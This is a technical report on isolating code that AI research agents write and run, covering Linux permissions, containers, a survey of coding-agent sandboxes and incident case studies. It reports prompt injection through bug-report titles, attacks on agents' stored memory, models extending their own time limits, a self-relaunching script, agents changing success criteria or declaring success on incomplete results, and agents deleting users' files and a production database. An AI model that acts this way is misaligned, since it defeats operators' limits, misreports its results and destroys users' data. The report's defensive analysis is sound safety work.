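# Running AI-Generated Experiments Safely: Process Isolation, Containers and the Host User Account

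## How research agents run the experiments they write

A research agent is a software system in which a language model plans experiments, writes the code for them, has the code run and revises it based on the results. The model produces only text, so a separate controlling program sends it requests, saves the code it returns, runs that code and reads the printed output. Researchers working on coding agents, which edit and test software for a programmer, call this layer around the model a "harness" or "scaffold". *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists tools, memory, sandboxes, permission boundaries and execution loops among the parts of the harness that turn a stateless model into a working agent.

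The experiments this report covers are computational, such as training a small neural network, comparing two algorithms or analysing a dataset. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI developed with university partners, runs only experiments of this kind. They are easy to repeat, which is part of their risk. The code is new each time, usually no person has read it, and it often runs on the same computer and under the same user account as the researcher's own work.

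### One turn of the loop

A researcher might want to know whether a lower learning rate (the size of each training step) improves an image classifier. The controlling program sends the model a description of the goal and any earlier results, and the model returns a Python script. The controlling program saves the script in a folder for that run and runs it with the Python interpreter. The script trains the classifier, prints its progress and writes the final accuracy to a small metrics file. When the script ends or a time limit expires, the controlling program reads the printed output, the metrics file and the exit code (a number that signals success or failure) and includes them in its next request to the model. The model then returns a corrected script if the last one crashed, or a further variation if it worked.

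No step in this cycle needs a person. At six minutes a turn, the loop executes a hundred scripts in ten hours. A failed experiment does not necessarily stop it. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) presents a research agent whose repair loop records how an experiment failed and generates a targeted fix, so a crash leads directly to the next script. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), an overview of the field, lists a range of systems that launch jobs, monitor them and iterate over failures in this way. One treats the whole task as a search through a tree of program variants.

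*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fully automated research system of the same name produced 166 complete papers in a public run of 417 hours, with a cluster of 160 GPUs (the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning). Before each experiment, one agent drafts an execution plan, and a second agent compares it with the research proposal and sends it back until the two agree. The first agent then does the work "with full tool permissions", and a single study can take hours or days. The review checks whether the plan is faithful to the proposal, so an approved plan can still lead to a script that deletes the wrong folder.

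### Where the script runs

The controlling program can run a script in three kinds of environment. The simplest is a child process on the host, the computer that runs the controlling program. One line of Python starts the script immediately, and the script can use the host's GPU, data and installed packages without further setup.

A container takes more preparation. It is a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Docker is the best-known tool for making one. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, kept apart from the host by hardware support in the processor. A separate physical computer, such as a rented server, also keeps the script off the host, but the script can still use any access key copied over with it.

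Published research agents differ in how they run experiments. *AutoResearchClaw* describes running all generated code in Docker containers that have network access while the system installs packages but not while the experiment runs. In FARS, the agent specifies the model to train, the number of GPUs and the settings, and a platform finds the machines and reclaims them afterwards. Tang and colleagues explain that direct access to the infrastructure would risk uncontrolled resource use, orphaned processes and operations that nobody could trace back to the plan.

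The term "sandbox" is used loosely, but strictly it means an execution environment with limits that the code inside cannot change. A separate folder for each run is not a sandbox, because a script can still open paths outside it. Nor is a virtual environment, which is a folder with its own set of Python packages and does not restrict access to anything. Descriptions of real systems often don't make clear whether they use a sandbox. Tang and colleagues write that their agent installs packages in an "isolated environment" on top of a base that it cannot modify, which could describe either a container or a second package folder next to a read-only one.

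### Processes, users and the kernel

A few operating system mechanisms determine what a script can do in each of these places. The details below apply to Linux.

A process is a running program with its own memory. To use a disk, a network card or another process, it must request access through the kernel, which allows or refuses each request. Every process also has a user ID (UID), the number of the account it runs under. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the UID with the file's owner and applies the permissions set for the owner, a named group or everyone else.

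When one process starts another, the new process (the child) inherits its parent's UID. By default it also receives a copy of the parent's environment variables, which are named text values such as the location of the home folder or, often, an access key for an online service. If the controlling program runs under the researcher's account (the host user), the experiment process and every process it starts also run under that account.

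A private SSH key, the file a researcher uses to log in to other machines, normally has permissions that let only its owner read it. These permissions protect the key from other people with accounts on the same computer, but an experiment process runs with the owner's UID, so the kernel lets it read the key. This is true whether the researcher wrote the program, downloaded it or had a language model write it.

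Containers also rely on two other Linux mechanisms, namespaces and control groups. A namespace gives a group of processes a separate view of one kind of resource, such as the list of running processes, the visible folders or the network connections. A control group measures what a set of processes uses and can cap it, for instance by limiting memory or the number of processes. An ordinary child process stays in its parent's namespaces and control group, so it gets no extra isolation or limits. A controlling program can change these settings for the child without using a full container. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. They found that on Linux it starts commands through Bubblewrap, a small tool that places them in new namespaces, makes chosen folders read-only and can cut off the network.

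### An example machine

The example machine is an invented workstation with an ordinary setup. It runs Linux and has one user account, 64 GB of memory, one GPU and 600 GB of free disk space. Its owner keeps an SSH key for the university's servers and a token for a cloud provider in files in the home folder. The controlling program runs under the same account and keeps the API key for its paid calls to the language model in an environment variable.

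### Four sources of harm

Damage on such a machine can come from coding errors, shortcuts around a limit, hostile material from third parties, or a model acting against its instructions.

Coding errors are probably the most frequent of the four. A script that saves a 6 GB checkpoint (a copy of the network's state) after every pass over the data fills the example machine's disk in 100 passes. Eight data-loading processes that use 10 GB each need 80 GB of memory, and on a machine with 64 GB the kernel starts killing processes, possibly including the controlling program. A clean-up command with an empty variable in its path can delete far more than one run's folder.

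A model may take shortcuts when a limit prevents it from reaching the goal in its instructions. Its code may extend the time allowed or change how the script measures success. Tang and colleagues write that an agent may depart from an experiment plan by adding experiments nobody requested, changing the success criteria or declaring success on incomplete results. They add that these departures are hard to detect afterwards because the agent controls both the execution and the report on it. *AutoResearchClaw* addresses one form of the problem by sending all metrics through a read-only evaluation program that the generated code cannot redefine.

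Experiments can bring in hostile material because they install packages, download datasets and read documentation. A malicious package runs code with the permissions of whoever installs or imports it. A document can contain instructions that the model may follow when they reach it as part of its input, an attack known as prompt injection. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case involving Cline, a coding agent for the VS Code editor. Text in the titles of bug reports caused shell commands to run in a copy of the workflow that sorts Cline's incoming reports. Anyone can write such a title if a project accepts reports from the public.

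A model acts against its instructions when it pursues something that nobody asked for or that its instructions forbid, such as copying a credential or keeping a process alive after the run should have ended. The purpose behind the code distinguishes this from a shortcut, but logs do not always show that purpose. Zhu and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported failures of network isolation during cybersecurity evaluations. Whatever their cause, such failures are a practical problem even for the companies that build the models.

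The kernel receives the same request in all four situations, with no information about the motive behind it. Weak safeguards, however, work better in some situations than in others. An instruction to write only in the current run's folder will prevent many coding errors, but it does not restrict a malicious package, which may also try a second route if the first is closed. Only limits that the code cannot change can be relied on against hostile code or a model that disregards its instructions.

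### What source-code surveys found

The best comparative evidence on current practice comes from coding agents, because researchers have compared the source code of many of them. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined 13 open-source systems, each at a fixed version, and recorded where each one runs the commands its model chooses.

| Isolation | Systems | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode | Commands run in a local shell with the user's rights |
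| New shell for each command | mini-swe-agent | Shell settings do not carry over; the user's rights remain |
| Checkpoints | Cline | A separate version history allows the user to undo file changes |
| Edits in memory | Moatless Tools | The system tracks file changes without writing them to disk |
| Operating-system sandbox | Codex CLI | The kernel restricts access to files and network |
| Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus | Commands run inside the container |
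| Not applicable | Agentless | The model writes patches and never runs commands of its own choice |

In this listing, the kernel enforces a boundary around the model's commands in six of the 13 systems: the five that use Docker, and Codex CLI. Most of the other entries address a different problem. Cline's checkpoints, for example, let a user reverse a bad edit to a project but cannot undo the leak of a key. Rombaut credits mini-swe-agent with "process-level isolation", which seems to overstate the protection, because a fresh shell keeps one command's settings from affecting the next but still runs under the host user's UID.

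Rombaut found no common standard among agents for interactive use. Gemini CLI and OpenCode have rules about which actions need the user's approval. Aider relies on the user being present and reading each change. In addition to its sandbox, Codex CLI uses a second language model that scores the risk of each action from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 80. Agents for automated benchmarks mostly settled on Docker, and Rombaut attributes this to their running unattended.

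Rombaut classified the systems alone, using language models to help navigate the code, and later checked 296 claims against the repositories, confirming 267 and correcting 19, mostly line numbers. The survey's age is a more serious limitation. Barbaste and colleagues read the July 2026 versions of eleven systems, six of which also appear in the earlier survey, and describe sandboxing in Gemini CLI on Linux, macOS and Windows. The two studies differ on Gemini CLI either because the code changed between the two readings or because they treat an optional sandbox differently. Barbaste and colleagues also list Docker and Bubblewrap as options for mini-swe-agent, so the table's entry for it applies only to its local mode. Five of their eleven systems (Aider, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi and Mistral Vibe) have no sandbox by default. A sixth, Hermes, has none when it runs commands locally, and in Claude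 Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user has to switch the sandbox on.

Zhu and colleagues assessed 40 coding agents, 13 of them closed-source, for ten security mechanisms such as network isolation and limits on file paths. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed 205 as present and 83 as absent, and could not resolve 112. About half of the confirmed mechanisms are opt-in, so an evaluator can learn little about a particular installation from a feature list. Even an active sandbox may cover less than its name suggests. Zhu and colleagues report that the Codex CLI mode that limits writing to the working folder still broadly allows reading. On the example machine, a script in that mode could probably still read the SSH key, and the network setting would determine whether the script could send it elsewhere.

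### From coding agents to research agents

Rombaut included only software engineering tools, so the share of systems with a real boundary, six in 13, does not estimate the share among research agents. The findings about mechanisms transfer better, because research agents launch code by the same means as coding agents, and some are coding agents with a different assignment. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports a study that used Claude Code and Codex in their sandbox modes to rerun published analyses. Each agent worked in one directory, and configuration files switched off web search and access to the rest of the system. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) describes a similar set-up, which copies each task's inputs into a temporary sandbox and keeps the expert's step-by-step procedure outside it. The stated purpose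 of this second set-up is to stop the answers from leaking to the agent rather than to protect the host, although one boundary can do both.

A research agent's working conditions are more like those of the benchmark agents than those of a programmer's assistant. It may run for days, and it often needs a GPU, large datasets and packages that it selects as it goes. Several of the interactive designs depend on approval prompts, which are no use when nobody is there to answer them. Running experiments overnight with an interactive coding agent and approvals switched off removes the agent's main safeguard, and the code still runs with all the rights of the user's account.

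## What generated code can reach when it runs as the host user

Before the first run, an operator can work out what an experiment process will be able to reach, because that depends on the account and the machine's settings, not on the code. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe the usual situation, in which the code runs on a developer's machine alongside the editor, the SSH keys and the source code of other projects. An ordinary child process starts with access to the whole home folder. Wang and Zheng argue that a tool for restricting such code, like their Sandlock for Linux, has to deny access to the rest of the home folder by default.

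### Files the account can read

On the example machine, generated code can read the SSH key and the cloud token. A passphrase encrypts the SSH key on disk, but many people load the key at login into a key agent, a background program that signs login requests for the user's other programs. The agent usually accepts requests from any process under the account, including generated code. Browser profiles, package manager settings and the configuration files of old projects often hold other credentials, so the owner's list of secrets is probably incomplete.

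Code running as the host user can also read the owner's other projects, which may include unpublished manuscripts, a company's source code or records about study participants. If a participant's medical history leaks, the owner can't replace it as they could a leaked key.

### Files the account can change

Generated code that runs as the host user can write to nearly everything in the user's home folder, including files that other programs run later. One example is the start-up script that the shell runs each time the user opens a terminal. Linux also lets each user keep a list of commands to run at set times, which the code can edit. A virtual environment belongs to the user who created it, so the code can replace the packages that other programs import from it. These changes take effect after the experiment has ended, in programs that the user starts and trusts.

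Generated code can also overwrite earlier results without an error message if it saves its metrics under the name of an earlier run. The same account usually owns the research agent's controlling program, prompts, memory notes and logs. A change to the evaluation code can distort the score of every later run, and deleting a log removes the evidence of what happened.

### Environment variables, processes and local services

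The controlling program can leave the model API key out of the environment variables it passes to the experiment process. This is worth doing because it keeps the key out of the log if a crash report lists all variables. Hostile code can still get the key, because Linux normally lets a process read the starting environment of other processes under the same account, and the controlling program's starting environment still contains it.

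A process can also terminate the user's other processes by sending them signals. A script that tries to free the GPU by ending all Python processes will also end the controlling program and any notebook the owner has open. Linux has a debugging interface that lets one process read another's memory. Some distributions restrict it to a process's own children, and the operator has to check whether theirs does.

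Local services, such as a notebook server, a database or a tool that records experiments, are programs that accept connections only from the same computer. Many require no password, on the assumption that a local connection comes from the owner. An experiment process on the host can also connect locally, so it can reach the services that have no password.

### Shared storage and job schedulers

A laboratory workstation often has access to a shared drive, which looks like an ordinary folder but keeps its files on a central server. If the research group can write to that folder, so can the experiment process, and an error there affects colleagues who never agreed to run the agent.

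A job scheduler such as Slurm runs users' programs on a computing cluster. Each job runs under the account of the person who submitted it and uses some of the group's share of computing time. Jobs continue after the experiment process on the workstation ends, so the controlling program's time limit does not stop them.

### The Docker group

Several of the agents in the previous section use Docker to contain generated code, but the way people usually install Docker gives their account more rights. A background service called the Docker daemon creates the containers. It normally runs as root, the administrator account, which the kernel exempts from nearly all permission checks. Programs send requests to the daemon through a socket, a connection point with permissions like those of a file. Only root and members of the `docker` group can use the socket. Other users need administrator rights for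 each Docker command, so many add themselves to the group.

Docker's installation guide warns that the `docker` group "grants root-level privileges to the user". Docker's security documentation says that a container can share any folder on the host, including the top-level folder that contains every file on the machine, with no limit on the container's access rights. The daemon carries out the request with its own rights, so a member of the group can read or change system files and other people's files without entering the administrator password. The documentation advises that only trusted users should control the daemon.

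Permanent membership in the docker group applies to every process in the login session, so an experiment running directly on the host can send requests to the Docker daemon even if the research agent never uses Docker. The installation guide's alternative is a group password, which limits access to programs started from one Docker-enabled shell. The guide says this is not a security boundary against malicious code under the same account, because such code can alter scripts or settings that the user later uses in that shell. For stronger isolation, it recommends rootless mode, in which the daemon runs without administrator rights, or Docker inside a virtual machine.

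`id -nG` lists an account's groups. An owner who leaves the `docker` group then has to log out completely, because processes already running keep their membership.

### The inventory for the example machine

The table applies to an experiment process that runs directly on the example machine. Its last three rows apply only if the machine has a shared drive, access to a cluster or an owner in the `docker` group.

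| What the code can reach | Main harm | What a coding error could do | What a hostile package could do | Does the effect outlast the experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH key and cloud token | Loss of secrets | Include a key in a log or a published folder | Send a copy to an outsider | Yes, until the owner replaces the key |
| Environment variables | Loss of secrets | Print the model API key in a crash report | Use the key at the owner's expense | Yes, until the owner cancels the key |
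| Other projects and documents | Damage to data, loss of secrets | Delete or overwrite a folder | Copy, alter or encrypt files | Yes |
| Earlier results | Damage to data | Overwrite a file of the same name | Change figures unnoticed | Yes |
| Start-up scripts and scheduled jobs | Lasting change | Break the user's terminal | Add a command that runs later | Yes, it can act again at each login or set time |
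| Installed packages | Lasting change | Install a version that breaks other projects | Alter a package that other programs import | Yes |
| The agent's code, prompts, memory and logs | Lasting change | Overwrite notes or the evaluation code | Steer later experiments or remove evidence | Yes |
| Other processes | Damage to data | Stop the controlling program or another job | Stop programs or, where the kernel allows it, read their memory | Unsaved work and copied secrets stay lost |
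| Local services | Damage to data | Write test records into a real database | Send commands to a service that asks for no password | Depends on the service |
| Shared drive | Damage to data | Delete or fill the group's storage | Alter files that colleagues use | Yes, and for other people |
| Job scheduler | Lasting change | Submit thousands of jobs | Run its own code on the cluster | Yes, until someone cancels the jobs |
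| Docker daemon | All of these | Delete other containers and their data | Read or change any file on the host | Yes |

The owner can restore deleted data from a backup, but has to revoke and replace a leaked key. Changes that the code made to the account's files can survive both steps. If a package added a command to the start-up script on Monday, Tuesday's backup contains that command, and the command can read the new key as soon as the owner saves it. After a hostile package has run with the account's rights, reinstalling from a source that the account could not write to is often easier than finding every change.

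### Accidental deletion of user files

The best-documented failures are accidents. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, fegome90-cmd reports that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, deleted files from the home folder of a Mac on 13 August 2025. The deleted files included personal documents unrelated to the project, and the user had no backup. Cursor's staff replied that users should run commands automatically only in an isolated environment where such a mistake cannot destroy their files.

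In a similar case in December 2025, a user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. The resulting command listed three project folders for deletion, along with a tilde, which the shell reads as the user's home folder. Docker sells sandboxes and has an interest in such stories, but Willison (2025) also reproduces Claude's later explanation to the user, which describes the same command and error.

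In July 2026, several people, including Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes a clean-up task in which a second agent, assigned to review the work, misread the variable that holds the path of the home folder. Shumer stopped the deletion after it had removed most of his files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI as saying that the model tried to redirect that variable to a temporary folder, made a mistake and deleted the real home folder instead. Sottiaux said that this happened most often when users ran Codex in full access mode, without a sandbox or automatic review of its actions.

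In each of these cases, the command needed only ordinary write permission, because the files belonged to the account that ran it. A research agent regularly poses the same risk, because its experiment scripts create and then delete temporary folders. If it runs a hundred scripts a night, a badly formed path in any one of them can delete the user's other files.

OpenAI has since changed Codex to verify the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on a report by The Decoder. This check probably helps with commands that the agent issues itself. It may not catch a deletion inside a Python script that the agent has started, and much of a research agent's file handling happens in such scripts.

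*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes a different protection, a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. The paper reports that on 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer user interactions than the baseline and matched its success rate.

Nobody has measured how often such deletions occur. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautions that social media posts are not reliable statistical evidence against a model. Information on how many people are exposed is slightly better. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents mostly through personal and university contacts and treats the result as anecdotal.

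### Changes to the agent's own files

An agent must be able to update some of the files that guide its later behaviour, which makes those files hard to protect. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested how far Linux can defend an agent's stored memory, instructions and configuration, which they call its self-state. They assumed that an attacker already controls the agent's decisions, for example through prompt injection, and has the agent's ordinary rights, but cannot reach the kernel, the monitoring tools or the protected backups.

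The team ran a small agent modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works on the user's own machine. The test agent handled coding, research questions, system operations and general assistance. The team used 176 harmless runs to train the detectors and another 60 to count false alarms. In 32 of those 60, the agent changed its own files for legitimate reasons. In 35 of the 55 attack runs, the team placed malicious content in a message, a file or a tool's output, and the agent then wrote it into its own files. In the other 20, the team made the harmful change itself, using the agent's account, for example by deleting a file or changing its permissions.

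Chen and colleagues tested protections for the agent's main memory file against six ways of changing it. Marking the file read-only blocked three as long as the agent owned it. Making root the owner blocked four. The agent could still delete the file or replace it, because Linux treats both as changes to the folder, which the agent could write to. Three stronger mechanisms blocked all six: a file attribute that forbids any change, and the kernel features AppArmor and Landlock, which restrict a program beyond the normal file permissions. These mechanisms also blocked an update that the operator had approved, because it came from the same user as the agent's changes.

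Let π(x) be the information a rule receives about an operation x, such as the user, the file and the type of operation. If π(a) = π(b) for a harmful write a and a legitimate write b, a rule that depends only on π must allow both or refuse both. A rule that also receives other information, such as whether the agent is in an approved update phase, could allow b and refuse a.

The detectors had a related difficulty. Some could not judge every run, so the totals in the table differ.

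| Detector | What it looks for | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Differences between two snapshots of the files | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | Activity that matches fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the kernel | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | Unusual links between processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Statistical model for each kind of work | Unusual size or timing of a write | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
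| Decision tree (CART) | Patterns learned from earlier runs | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE raised an alarm in every harmless run in which the agent had updated its files, so it detected changes rather than attacks. The decision tree raised few false alarms, but it could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks and caught 15. Logs were more useful for establishing what had happened. In 21 attack runs and 21 matching harmless runs, they always showed which file had changed and that the agent had written to it, although this information looked the same in both groups.

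In a separate test, backups in protected storage that the agent could not reach restored the files after all eight attacks. Backups under the agent's own account restored files after ordinary corruption, but were lost when the attack also deleted backups. Restoring a backup also discards any legitimate updates made since it was taken, and someone still has to decide which version is safe.

The 60 harmless runs came from only 20 scenarios with one agent, so the false-alarm rates will differ elsewhere. The difficulty with prevention should apply more widely, because it comes from the shared account. A research agent can avoid part of this difficulty because its controlling program needs to write prompts, memory and logs, but an experiment process normally does not. If experiments run under a separate account or kernel restrictions, Linux can block their writes to these files and still allow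 the controlling program's. Harmful text could still enter the memory through results that the controlling program saves.

### Two common replies

Running generated code without root access protects the operating system and other users' accounts, and operators sometimes cite this as a reason to run it directly on the host. It does not protect files that belong to the account running the code. On a workstation with one account, those include all the irreplaceable files, whereas the owner can reinstall the system in an afternoon.

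Two users describe losses on Windows in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One was using the app's full access mode when files disappeared from the project, the desktop and other local folders. The other had asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from one project and noticed the wider deletion only when "permission denied" errors appeared for certain application files. Permissions protected those files, but the user lost about 700 GB of others. On Linux, generated code may also be able to act as root if the host user belongs to the `docker` group or has administrator rights without a password.

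Even if nothing important is stored on the machine, generated code can use the machine's credentials to reach other systems. *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how a Cursor agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company, in late April 2026. A single request to Railway, the hosting provider, removed the database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds. The crisis lasted 30 hours, and Railway recovered the data from internal backups that it did not advertise to customers. Keeping the workstation empty would not have prevented the deletion, because the database was on Railway's servers and Railway accepted the agent's request.

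The example machine has similar connections. The SSH key gives access to the university's servers, the cloud token may allow a program to create or delete rented machines, and each call made with the model API key costs money. The reply is sound for a dedicated computer that has no shared drives or access to internal services, holds only narrowly limited keys, and has all its results copied elsewhere. To check whether a machine qualifies, the operator can list everything that would need replacing if a stranger spent an hour in the logged-in session. Any outside system on that list belongs in the inventory too.

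## What separate processes, separate directories and code checks protect against

A research agent that runs code directly on the host can still start every script as a separate process, give it its own folder, keep its packages in a virtual environment and inspect the code before running it. These precautions take almost no effort and prevent many accidents. However, the entire inventory in the previous section still applies, because the code keeps all the rights of the host user.

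### What a separate process does

A controlling program written in Python could run the model's script inside its own process, because Python can execute text as code. The script would then share the controlling program's memory and could accidentally overwrite its variables. A crash in a compiled library such as PyTorch would end the controlling program and the whole research run. If the script runs as a child process instead, the kernel gives it separate memory. A crash then ends only the child, and the controlling program receives the exit code and error output it needs for its next request to the model.

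Every new process also starts clean. When the old process ends, its changed settings and half-loaded data disappear and its GPU memory is freed. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes an agent that typed all its commands into one long terminal session, which stopped responding for 82 minutes. The agent suspected that the terminal was waiting for the end of a block of text, and it sent the interrupt signal several times. If each script had run in a new process with a time limit, the controlling program could have ended the stuck script and started another.

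The parent process controls what the child process starts with. *Sandbox*, the documentation of a small data-analysis assistant, describes a parent that removes API keys from the child's environment variables and sets time and resource limits on the child. Removing the keys protects only against accidental leaks.

### What a separate directory does

A process directory is a folder that the controlling program creates for one experiment process. The program sets it as the process's working directory, where relative paths start, so a script that saves `metrics.json` writes to that folder. Two scripts running at the same time can use the same file name without overwriting each other's results, and each run's code, output and metrics stay together for later inspection.

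An absolute path, which begins with a slash, starts at the top of the file system whatever the working directory is, so it can lead outside the process directory. A relative path can also lead outside by using two dots, which refer to the folder above. The kernel allows both wherever the host user has permission.

A reused folder can also carry old files into a new run. If the controlling program doesn't empty the folder and a script crashes before saving its results, the previous script's metrics are still there, and the program may read them as new. RSI-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, avoids this by deleting and recreating the working folder for every task run.

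### Parallel workers in AI Scientist-v2

AI Scientist-v2, the successor to Sakana AI's first research agent, runs several experiments at once. codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, traces the process through the source code. The system first gets any implementation working, then tunes it, tries new ideas and finally removes components one at a time to find out which ones matter. In each stage, up to four workers run in parallel by default, each drafting a new program, repairing one that failed or improving the best one so far. The experiments are PyTorch scripts that run on a GPU and save numerical results to files.

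After each stage, the system runs the best program three more times with different random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices), in case the first result was luck. The three copies differ only in their seed, so they probably use the same file names. In a shared folder, the last copy to finish would overwrite the other two copies' results, leaving nothing to compare. The software appears to give each worker its own process directory and to read the time limit for a script from a configuration file. An operator should confirm both in the installed version, and check whether the limit also ends any processes the script has started.

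codepointer also describes how the system makes its figures. The model does not see the measured numbers, so it cannot alter them. It writes a plotting script that loads the result files, and its instructions tell it to use only their full and exact paths. This is a good protection against invented data. It also means that generated code opens files by absolute path as part of its normal work, and the same line of code with a different path would open the SSH key.

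The developers leave the actual isolation to the user. According to BestHub's *How AI Scientist‑v2 Is Pioneering Fully Automated Scientific Discovery*, they warn in the project's README that generated code may import unsafe packages, access the network without controls or start unexpected processes. They advise users to run the software in a Docker container and to assess the risks themselves. The system has since become well known. Lu, Lu and colleagues presented The AI Scientist in *Nature* in March 2026 (*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*). Many people who install it will be trying such a system for the first time, and they have to set up the container on their own.

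### The AI Scientist incidents of 2024

The problems in that warning had already occurred in the first version. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *The AI Scientist* that their implementation had "minimal direct sandboxing". Each project began with a small working template, such as a script that trains a language model on Shakespeare. The coding agent Aider edited the experiment script, and the system ran it. If the run failed or timed out, the system reported this to Aider, which could repair the code and try again up to four times.

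In one run, the model added a system call that launched the experiment script again. Sakana AI wrote in its announcement that the script ended up "endlessly calling itself". The number of Python processes grew until somebody intervened by hand. The model had been told in its prompt that a certain command would run after each change, and it may have misread this as a request to put the command into the code.

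On the example machine, such a script could use up all 64 GB of memory within minutes. If each copy needs 1 GB and starts the next copy after five seconds, 64 copies fill the memory in 320 seconds. A two-hour time limit would come too late, and the copies might keep running even then, because stopping the original script does not automatically stop them.

In another run, the model changed the code to save a checkpoint at every update step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. The paper does not give the size of each file, but 5,000 checkpoints of 200 MB each, for example, would take up 1 TB. The example machine has 600 GB free, so checkpoints of that size would fill its disk after 3,000 steps, or 50 minutes at one step per second.

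Some experiments exceeded the time limit, and in some of these cases the model tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. Chris Lu, the paper's lead author, told the technology news site The Stack that the limit was two hours per experiment and that the prompts never mentioned it. The model set system alarms in Python and tried unsuccessfully to lengthen the timeout. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes one of the edits as a change from two hours to four.

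The model also occasionally imported Python libraries that the researchers did not know. The paper mentions no harm from this, but any of the libraries could have been malicious.

Lu and colleagues wrote that bypassing the experimenter's constraints has potential implications for AI safety, but Lu told The Stack that the model "was just trying to debug issues it would run into". A model that hasn't been told about a limit may well treat a timeout as another bug to fix. Stating the limit in the prompt takes one sentence and would probably have prevented some of these edits, though it would not have stopped a model that does not follow the prompt.

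The accounts also differ on the setting. Dharna and colleagues call it a controlled sandbox, which seems inconsistent with the original paper's description unless the researchers ran the whole system inside an outer container. If they did, that container did not effectively limit disk space or the number of processes.

Each incident has a fairly simple remedy.

| Incident | Limit that would have contained it | What the limit leaves open |
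|---|---|---|
| The script relaunched itself | A cap on the number of processes, and a way to end all of them together | The experiment still fails |
| Checkpoints filled nearly a terabyte | A cap on disk space | Many smaller runs can fill the disk together |
| The model edited the time limit | A clock in a program that the experiment cannot change | The model may waste further attempts on the same idea |
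| The code imported unfamiliar libraries | A fixed set of installed packages that the experiment cannot add to | An approved package can still contain hostile code |

Lu and colleagues recommended containers, storage limits and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, which the system uses to search for scientific papers. A container would have stopped the relaunching script from overloading the machine only if the operator had also capped the container's processes or memory.

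### The missing output folder

According to the same passage, the lack of guardrails sometimes helped. The researchers had forgotten to create the results folder in one of their templates. In every successful run that produced a paper, the AI fixed this error when it occurred.

This involves a selection effect, because a run that could not save its results was unlikely to end in a paper. Still, the repair seems to have been common. The template concerned grokking, a sudden improvement in a network's accuracy on new data long after it has learned its training data. Four language models proposed 204 ideas for it, and the system kept 180 as novel. Of these, 115 passed the experiment stage and 104 led to completed papers.

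A sandbox would almost certainly have allowed this repair. The model had to add a line that creates a folder inside the run's own working area, where an experiment needs write access anyway to save its results. The other benefit Lu and colleagues mention, unexpected results and plots, came from the model's freedom to rewrite the code, which a sandbox does not restrict.

Some useful repairs need more access, such as installing a missing package or downloading a missing dataset. A strict boundary turns both into errors, so the operator has to supply packages and datasets in advance or provide a controlled way to request them. The operator also learns from these errors that the template was incomplete. If the agent fixes such a mistake without reporting it, people may not notice that each run has fixed it slightly differently.

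### Keeping the time limit out of reach

If the time limit is set in the experiment script, the model can change it the next time it revises the script. The controlling program should therefore store the limit itself, run the script as a child process, time it, and end it when the time is up.

When the experiment and the controlling program share an account, separate processes, separate directories and code checks protect reliably against mistakes but not against hostile code, which can edit or stop the controlling program. To prevent this, the operator has to run the experiment under a different account or in a real sandbox.

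The time limit should count elapsed time. Linux can also limit processor time, but a script waiting for a download that never arrives uses almost none and could wait for days.

A time limit on each script does not limit the total time for a series of runs. In the first AI Scientist, four further attempts that each reached the two-hour limit would have added eight hours to one experiment. The README of *AutoResearchClaw* lists a default of 300 seconds per run and up to ten rounds of improvement, which adds up to 50 minutes before any change of direction. An operator who pays for electricity or rented GPUs needs a second limit for the whole project.

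### Ending every process

An experiment process often starts others, such as the helper processes that PyTorch can use to load data. If Python's standard function for running a program is given a timeout, it kills only the process it started when the timeout expires. The helpers may keep running, hold on to GPU memory and slow down the next experiment.

Searching for leftover processes by name is unreliable and can match the wrong ones. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, a command meant to kill a script by searching all command lines for its name also matched the agent, because the agent's command line contained the full text of its task, including script names. On a workstation, a search for "python" would match every notebook the owner has open.

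The controlling program can instead start each experiment in a new process group, a set of processes that can receive a signal together. Child processes join their parent's group automatically. RSI-Bench kills the whole group at the deadline. This works for most scripts, but a process can leave its group, as some ordinary programs do when they move to the background.

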